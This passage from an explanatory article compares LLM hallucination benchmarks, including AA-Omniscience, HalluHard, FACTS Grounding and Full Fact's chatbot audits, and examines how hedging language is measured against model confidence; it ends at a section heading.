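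A second model grades each response. At launch the grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives Jackson and colleagues tried. They illustrate the four grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

| Grade | Example response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | Matches the reference answer |
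| Partially correct | "25" | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Contradicts the reference answer |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" | Gives no answer |

One example in SimpleQA's grading prompt is a question about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, but a response that admits ignorance and adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet counts as not attempted. A model can thus name wrong candidates without being graded incorrect if it first says that it doesn't know. But a tentative guess that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect.

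"Not attempted" also covers refusals, so a model that declines a question about a pathogen because of a safety rule gets the same grade as one that says it doesn't know the answer. The rules for partial answers are a little inconsistent. For a target of "100 million", "100.2 million" is graded correct, but for a target of "28", "28.1 million" is graded partially correct. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the target is "1.5.0".

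### Three scores from the same counts

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $a$ the number of questions not attempted. AA-Omniscience reports

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and is above zero only if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it got partly right or left unanswered.

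The invented Model A answered most questions correctly, but it never abstained, so every question it didn't get right was a wrong answer and its hallucination rate is 100%. If hedged answers count like any others, Model B gave wrong answers to 11 of the 42 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 26%.

The three formulas are linked. If $A$ is accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

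$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \bigl(A - H(1-A)\bigr)$$

The factor $1-A$ means that the hallucination rate affects the net score less as accuracy rises. If a model lowers its hallucination rate from 60% to 10% and its accuracy doesn't change, its net score rises by 40 points at 20% accuracy but only 10 points at 80% accuracy.

### The first results

Artificial Analysis published the benchmark on 16 November 2025, with results for 36 models. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36 models. The shares of wrong answers, and the net scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were calculated from the published figures.

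| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another; the paper gives 26%. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as this small model, but its net score was lower because it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly.

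That ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could take off half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold to 33%. Under that penalty, GPT-5 would have scored about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, both still behind Claude 4.1 Opus.

Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a rate of 51%, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score. This is some evidence that size mainly affects how many facts a model stores, and that whether it abstains when it lacks a fact depends more on how developers train it.

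### Two routes to a high score

The leading models have improved so much that Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

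Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Another 9% or so were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

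Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4% each. They gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. They also gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2. The three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that puts their accuracy at no more than about 66%. Each therefore failed to give a fully right answer to at least a third of the questions, and on nearly all of those it abstained or was partly right.

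A model can get a high net score by answering many questions correctly or by rarely giving a wrong answer. A model with 66% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score within three points of Fable 5.2, whose accuracy is 13 points higher. If Fable 5.2 cut its own hallucination rate to 4%, its net score would rise by 11 points.

The original question set showed a similar contrast shortly before it was replaced. In a September 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score at 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, although Claude Fable models had the three highest accuracies. The figures imply that GPT-6 Astra was wrong on at most 22% of the questions and Fable 5.1 on 24%. Net scores can also stay the same when behaviour changes. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had equal net scores, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 73%.

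Some of the answers behind the Claude Fable scores came from a different Claude model. Anthropic's service can pass requests flagged by its safety filters to another Claude model, and Artificial Analysis tests Fable models with this fallback switched on. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback produced about 4% of the output across all its benchmarks. For the earlier Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions from AA-Omniscience and similar tests. The published scores therefore describe the service as customers would use it. Without the fallback, some of those questions might have been refused, and the grader would have counted the refusals as not attempted.

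### When a low hallucination rate misleads

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model's answers are reliable. A March 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists accuracy and hallucination rates on the original questions for well over 200 model entries. Those two rates are enough to calculate the other columns of this table.

| Model, March 2026 | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
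|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 54% | 42% | 4% | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (very high effort) | 52% | 42% | 6% | 87% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% | 41% |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 27% | 25% | 48% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 17% | 22% | 61% | 26% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 91% | 1% | 99% | 92% |
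| Gemma 3 270M | 1% | 32% | 67% | 32% | 97% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates of any model, but its definite answers to these questions were wrong more often than right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost twice the hallucination rate, but 71% of its definite answers were right. The last column, which shows the share of definite answers that were right, is more useful for judging an answer already received, while the hallucination rate matters more to someone who expects to ask many questions that the model can't answer.

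Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model from Google, got fewer than 1% of the questions right. It still had a lower hallucination rate than GLM-5, a far more capable model from the Chinese company Z AI, because it gave no usable answer to two thirds of the questions. The grader also records an empty response as not attempted, so Gemma's rate, like some other low rates, may reflect a failure to answer rather than a judgement that it didn't know. Other tiny models have ranked even better. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the September snapshot, at 1%, and LFM3-1.7B is third on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

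The March snapshot lists Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus as having the lowest hallucination rates, both 0%, most likely because the page treated missing results as zeros. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch, and neither model appears in the page's detailed lists of accuracy and hallucination rates. A third list, of results by domain, appears to be sorted from the highest net score to the lowest. Claude 4.1 Opus is between GLM-5, with a score of 2, and GPT-5.2, with −1, which is where a model with a score of exactly zero would go. The 0% entries were gone by September.

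The rate has another problem, which affects the best models. Artificial Analysis describes it as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. This assumes that the model could have identified its wrong answers in advance. Suppose a model is 87% sure of its answer to each of 91 questions and less than 50% sure on 9 others, and that its confidence is perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it should answer the 91 and abstain on the 9. It would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 57%. Fable 5.2 has these same figures, so although it may well be overconfident, its hallucination rate can't establish that.

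The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

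This matters because Artificial Analysis uses accuracy and the hallucination rate, not the net score, in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100 to the company's Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that never answered would get 5 points in total, the same as one that answered every question and got half of them right. At Fable 5.2's current figures, replacing one abstention with a right answer would slightly lower its combined points from the two measures, because the higher hallucination rate would subtract more than the extra accuracy would add. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one would improve both measures.

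The net score doesn't have this quirk, but a model that never answers scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 models at launch. The most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

### The same models on different tests

If caution were a fixed trait of a model, the models that abstain most on one test should abstain most on another. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified also consist of short factual questions, but they don't encourage models to admit ignorance as AA-Omniscience does. The next table compares the share of questions that models declined on those tests with the share of AA-Omniscience questions on which they were neither right nor wrong in March 2026. The AA-Omniscience figure includes partial answers, which are probably a small part of it. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial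 Analysis also gives the share of questions attempted, which implies that the model gave partial answers to about 2% of all questions.

| Model | Other test | Declined on that test | Partly right or no answer on AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | SimpleQA | 75% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 1% | 31% (August 2024 version), 50% (November 2024 version) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | SimpleQA Verified | 82% | 61% with reasoning, 65% without |
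| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA Verified | 64% | 36% with or without reasoning |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 2% | 22% |

The three newer models ranked in the same order by abstention rate on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained most and Gemini 3.1 Pro least, though the gap between them shrank from 80 points to about 40. The order of the two older models reversed. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of SimpleQA questions but answered 65% of AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly. GPT-4o almost never declined on SimpleQA, but it did not fully answer between a third and a half of the AA-Omniscience questions.

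The tests differ in their questions, prompts and graders, so the table can't show which of these caused the change. The prompt could plausibly explain changes in both directions. Telling a model that it's acceptable not to know could make GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstain more, and demanding just the answer could suppress explanations the Claude models might otherwise have given for not answering. Whatever the cause, a high rate of guessing on one benchmark is weak evidence that training gave a model a general habit of guessing. It may only show how the model responds to that kind of question under that prompt.

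### Reasoning and questions without an answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a right answer, so a model with complete knowledge would never need to abstain. More knowledge may not be enough on AbstentionBench, because a model trained on everything written about Harfold could still miss a false premise about its bridge. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on AbstentionBench.

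Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after reasoning training. The March snapshot allows a partial check of whether reasoning has the same effect on ordinary factual recall, because Artificial Analysis tested many models with reasoning switched off and on. All the figures in this table are derived except those for right answers.

| Model | Right, reasoning off → on | Wrong, off → on | Partly right or no answer, off → on |
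|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high effort when on) | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 7% → 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% → 22% | 32% → 22% | 46% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% → 25% | 69% → 53% | 5% → 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 71% → 54% | 5% → 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 40% → 23% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 27% → 4% |

Reasoning halved GPT-5.1's wrong answers and made it abstain far more often. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet gave about a third fewer wrong answers and almost the same number of right ones, which suggests that it used reasoning more to check answers than to find them. GLM-4.6, by contrast, almost stopped abstaining when it reasoned, and most of its additional answers were wrong.

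These results don't contradict AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training. Each model here had that training in both modes, which differed only in whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The results do show that more reasoning doesn't consistently increase or reduce guessing. Even within one model, the effect can change with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 6 percentage points more of the questions right at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, and 7 points more of them wrong.

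## How models differ in long answers and answers based on sources

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA grade single short answers. People also ask chatbots to explain the law on a subject, review research or summarize a report, and their replies may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Researchers score such replies claim by claim, or check them against a document the user supplied. A model's error rate can differ greatly between these tests. Without web search, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of about 4% on one test and 65% on another. Web search lowers the rates considerably, but models with search still make many claims that their cited sources don't support.

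### Scoring claims one by one

In claim-level checking, a program (usually another language model) splits an answer into single claims and looks for evidence on each one. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. FActScore (2023) and LongFact (2024) established the method. For example, "The Mill Lane footbridge is a steel bridge that opened in 1934 and replaced a ford" contains three claims. If records confirm the steel and the year but don't mention a ford, the sentence scores 67%. A claim without evidence lowers the score even if it is true.

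A model can raise this score without knowing more, by making fewer claims or vaguer ones. Suppose three models describe the footbridge. The first writes a full account with 12 claims, of which the evidence supports 9. The second says only that the bridge is on Mill Lane in Harfold and is for pedestrians. The third makes 10 claims that are too vague to be wrong, such as "it opened in the twentieth century" and "it helps people get across". The first answer is the most useful, but it scores 75%, while the other two score 100%.

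Tests of this kind therefore usually report recall as well, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard*. Recall measures how much of what a good answer should contain is actually there. A simple version sets a target of $K$ supported claims. If an answer makes $N$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

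where $P$ is the share supported, $R$ is recall and $F$ combines the two. With a target of 10, the three answers score as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | $P$ | $R$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 9 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Vague | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The recall term penalizes the short answer, but the vague answer now gets a perfect score because the formula counts claims without measuring how informative they are. To catch vagueness, a test has to specify which facts the answer must contain.

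Google's image test, FACTS Multimodal, checks whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts them. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), human annotators listed these facts for each question. For a photograph of a Mexican locomotive, they were its identity and its year of introduction, 1949. One response identified the locomotive but dated its model line to 1939 and the locomotive itself to 1945, so it covered one fact and contradicted the other. A vaguer answer, such as "It dates from the last century", would have avoided the contradiction but still failed to cover the year.

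A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check on 68% of responses and the contradiction check on 57%. For GPT-5, the figures were 60% and 65%. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 46% and 44%, but a test for contradictions alone would have put GPT-5 eight points ahead. However, human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions that the automated judge flagged.

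### HalluHard

HalluHard tests models in conversations where they have to cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the legal, research and medical domains, and checked five randomly chosen claims from each response. A judge model searched the web, opened the cited source and checked whether it existed as described and whether it fully supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination. In coding, the judge read the whole response and failed it if any installation step, import or function call was made up.

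This standard is strict because a correct statement of the law counts as a hallucination if the citation has the wrong year or page, or if the cited case supports only part of the statement. A hallucination rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the claims are false. The test is lenient in other ways. In the legal domain, a program extracts only claims with citations, so a false statement without one isn't counted. Under the judge's instructions, a statement that expresses uncertainty about what a source says also counts as an abstention rather than an error. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging, whereas a hedged wrong answer on SimpleQA still counts as wrong.

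The table shows error rates for some of the models, all released between August and December 2025. Lower is better.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
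| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |

Larger models made fewer errors within the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Size had no consistent effect on the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but that rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. HalluHard's rate includes supported claims in the total, so a model's rate falls directly as it knows more.

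Claude 4.5 Haiku left most AA-Omniscience questions unanswered, but it had an error rate of 80% on HalluHard, far higher than Claude Opus 4.5's. This suggests a model's caution on short questions may not carry over to long answers.

Another experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this. They wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, and models abstained on these far more often than in long answers. Models were more likely to abstain on an invented artwork or research paper than on a real but little-known one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains nothing consistent about invented things, but just enough about obscure ones to prompt a guess. If so, a real footbridge mentioned in a few documents would be a riskier subject than an invented one.

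Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per response makes models comparable even if some write more than others. This stops long responses from dominating the average. But if a model makes only five safe claims, the judge checks those five, so the model can still lower its error rate by saying less. At least one model improved without saying less. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46% with reasoning switched off to 29% at low reasoning effort, while the number of claims available to check rose from 1,267 to 1,449. Raising the effort further had no steady effect, with error rates of 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting.

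### How early errors carry forward

In the legal, research and medical conversations, models made more errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes because each response is based on the whole conversation so far. To test this, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first turn of the research conversations appeared again later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%), GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (13%) and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

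Some errors clearly carry forward, but for most models the repeats are too few to explain many of the later errors. A model could also build on a mistake without repeating the reference, for example by answering a follow-up question about a study it had made up.

The questions may also get harder. In the legal domain, the second model is instructed to ask specific, focused follow-up questions, and models do worst on detailed questions. In coding, error rates fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a shift from broad requests to build something to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function. A change in difficulty could also explain some of the rise in the other domains. Replacing the wrong references in the first response with correct ones, then asking the same follow-up question, would separate the two explanations.

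### Web search lowers error rates

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. Search lowered the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Six of the eight scores behind these averages fell, but the error rate rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The HalluHard website lists a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2-thinking.

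On research questions, search reduced the share of claims whose source didn't exist or didn't match its description from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A more common error with search was going beyond what the source said, which happened in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have cited papers after seeing little more than a title and a summary. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often used research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and summarize, which probably explains part of Claude's lower error rate on these questions, though Claude may also read its sources more carefully.

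In OpenAI's own tests, models also had lower error rates when they could search. On FActScore, GPT-5-thinking's error rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it, while the older o3's fell from 24.2% to 5.7% (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). The charts show only error rates, so we can't tell from them whether the models also said less when they could search.

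GPT-5-thinking's reported hallucination rate without web search was 3.7% on FActScore and 65% on HalluHard. Most of this difference probably comes from the tests, because HalluHard questions require specialist detail and a claim fails if its citation is inexact. An error rate for long answers is therefore of little use for judging a model unless other models have been scored on the same test.

### Faithful to the document, wrong about the world

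When a user supplies a document, a test can check the answer against that document alone. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request, and several judge models mark the response in two stages. They first disqualify responses that don't do what the user asked, so a model can't score well with a short, safe reply. Then they count a response as accurate only if the document supports all of it.

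This all-or-nothing marking gives lower scores than marking each claim separately. Suppose a model writes responses of 20 claims, and the document supports each claim with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that a whole response passes is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, even though only one claim in fifty is unsupported on average.

The FACTS suite also includes Parametric, a test in which models answer short questions without search. The answers are in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues reported these scores in December 2025.

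| Model | Grounding: responses fully supported by the document | Parametric: questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 43% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

Staying within a document (grounding) and recalling facts are different abilities. o3 answered more than three times as many questions from memory as GPT-5 mini, but was much worse at grounding. Newer models aren't always better at grounding. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on grounding, a gap larger than the margins of error. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding.

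A model can pass this test with a false answer, such as the misprinted "1943" from the leaflet about the footbridge. If it silently corrects the year to 1934, it fails, because nothing in the leaflet supports that year. The most helpful reply would probably be that the leaflet gives 1943 but other records give 1934. Under a strict reading, this fails too, because the second date comes from outside the leaflet. The test suits someone who wants an accurate summary of a contract much better than someone who wants to know when the bridge opened.

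The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* also treats outputs that contradict reality and outputs that depart from the given context as separate categories. It tested 37 Chinese and American models, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first.

The reliability of grounding tests depends on how accurately the answers are judged. Since 2023, the AI company Vectara has used its own hallucination detection model to rank models by how faithfully they use supplied text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the limitations of such detectors led Vectara to build a new judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations.

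A further problem with FACTS is that Google designed the suite and also makes the model that came first overall. The journalism and technology network Hacks/Hackers, in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, credits Google with using outside data and keeping some questions private, but calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data science platform Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests. Kaggle belongs to Google, so this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Google's lead is narrower on grounding than its overall result suggests, and GPT-5 is level with two of the three Gemini models in the table.

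### Audits of public chatbots

Fact-checkers have begun to test chatbots on the kinds of question that the public asks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the responses to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

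Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality is whether the claims are accurate, and timeliness is whether they are up to date. Consistency is whether a model gives materially the same answer from day to day and when the question is reworded. Transparency includes citing good sources and communicating uncertainty, so appropriate hedging can improve a model's score, unlike in most of the benchmarks above. Civic responsibility covers balance and not spreading misinformation.

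Chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and in one case a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

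Claim-level checking could easily miss both outdated facts and missing caveats. Many working-age adults in England pay a charge for prescriptions, while patients in Scotland don't. A checker that looks up "many adults pay a charge for prescriptions" will find official pages that support it, but the answer misleads a reader in Scotland. A chatbot that finds last year's benefit rate on a government website can also report its source accurately and still be wrong. In both cases the chatbot commits to more than the evidence justifies, and a short qualification such as "in England" or "as of last year" would fix it.

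Auditors also have to decide how to count a chatbot's non-responses. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts them separately from repeated falsehoods in its audits. If it published only the number of falsehoods, a chatbot that avoided every question about the news would look like the most reliable one.

Full Fact's audit asked each chatbot 22 questions a day for ten weeks. That yields about 1,540 answers per chatbot, enough to measure how much the answers vary. But 22 questions, all chosen by one organization for a British audience, are too few and too narrow to give a reliable error rate for chatbots in general. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* also mentions a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The October result was better, but the task was different, so it doesn't show that the chatbots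 had improved.

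## Whether hedging words match the model's own confidence

Hedges help readers only if the model tends to use them when it is less sure. On short factual questions, models almost never hedge unless told to, even when their answers change from one attempt to the next. When told to hedge, they do, but their hedges match their confidence only loosely. They are fairly consistent about which answers they hedge, but their choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries little information about their confidence.

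### Counting words from a list

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) scored explanations that four models wrote about moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They counted confidence markers such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted the number of uncertainty markers such as "seems" and "perhaps", and adjusted for length. A 200-word explanation with one "clearly" and three uses of "perhaps" scores −1 per 100 words.

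The result depends heavily on which words count as hedges. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a broad list of hedges, including "often", "roughly" and "typically", for models' written reasoning. The sentence "The bridge is roughly 20 metres long, often floods and might have opened in 1934" contains three hedges by that list, but only one by a list of modal verbs. Only "might" weakens the writer's commitment. "Roughly" makes the length less precise, and "often" is part of the claim about flooding.

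Word lists also make mistakes because they ignore context. "The bridge may have opened in 1934" expresses doubt, but "cyclists may use the bridge" gives permission. "It is not certain that the bridge opened in 1934" is a hedge, although it contains the booster "certain". If a model writes that a leaflet describes the date as "probably 1943", the hedge comes from the leaflet. A program can screen out some of these cases by checking the neighbouring words, but it will still miss "either 1934 or 1936", which conveys doubt without any word from the list. A total for the whole text also doesn't show which claim each hedge applies to.

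### Scoring decisiveness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score each claim for decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give to the claim based only on the wording of the response. "It opened in 1934" should score close to 1, and "It may have opened in 1934" perhaps 0.5. A judge model reads the question and the response, picks out the claim and scores it. Because the judge reads whole sentences, it can link each hedge to a claim and handle cases where a word like "may" expresses permission, is negated or appears in a quotation.

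The method's weak point is that it relies on the judge to interpret hedges correctly. To test this, Yona and colleagues added hedging phrases to 100 answers. The judge's average score for each phrase generally agreed with the probabilities people had given it in a survey.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, got a much worse result for the same scoring method. They added hedges to 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between the method's scores and people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The results may differ because averaging over many answers hides errors on individual ones. A new prompt and a different judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the correlation to 0.67. On 800 longer texts that people had rated directly, it was 0.68, which still leaves more than half of the variation in human ratings unexplained ($0.68^2$ is 0.46). The scores are good enough to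 compare averages over thousands of answers, but not to judge a single answer.

### Asking people

Human ratings don't require a judge model, but they are slow to collect and people disagree. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people for each of seven languages and dropped those who failed attention checks. The raters read 80 answers in their language and gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Their roughly 5,000 judgements covered only 560 expressions. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi, and some raters' ranges for the same expression didn't overlap.

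Terranova and colleagues estimated ratings for new phrases by looking up the most similar phrases that people had already rated. These estimates were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a language model they fine-tuned for the same task.

Human ratings, word counts and decisiveness scores don't measure how confident a particular model is when it uses a phrase. Researchers need to compare the wording with the model's intrinsic confidence to see whether the two match.

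### The faithfulness measure

Yona and colleagues call a response faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. For a response with $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

where dec is decisiveness and conf is intrinsic confidence. To estimate confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. A judge model decides what counts as a contradiction, and a more precise version of the same date doesn't. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

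Suppose a model writes "The Mill Lane footbridge is a steel bridge, and it may have opened in 1934." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1.0 and the second 0.5. Of 20 further answers, 8 say that the bridge is wooden, so the model's confidence in steel is 0.6. Ten give a different year, so its confidence in 1934 is 0.5. The faithfulness score is

$$1 - \frac{|1.0 - 0.6| + |0.5 - 0.5|}{2} = 1 - \frac{0.4 + 0}{2} = 0.8$$

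The hedge on the year matches the model's confidence exactly, and all the lost points come from the unhedged claim about steel. An unnecessary hedge would also lower the score. If all 20 answers had agreed on 1934, "may have" would have left a gap of 0.5.

Longer answers are harder to compare because a new answer may not mention the claim being checked. Under the method of Yona and colleagues, leaving out the claim doesn't contradict it, so the model's measured confidence stays high. Liu and colleagues instead check whether each new answer supports the claim, so a minor detail that the model knows well but usually leaves out could look doubtful.

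Liu and colleagues tried other measures of confidence but left them out of their main experiments because they matched decisiveness poorly. Choosing a measure partly because it fits the wording would tend to make models look more faithful, so this choice is unlikely to explain the low scores below.

### Faithful hedges on false claims

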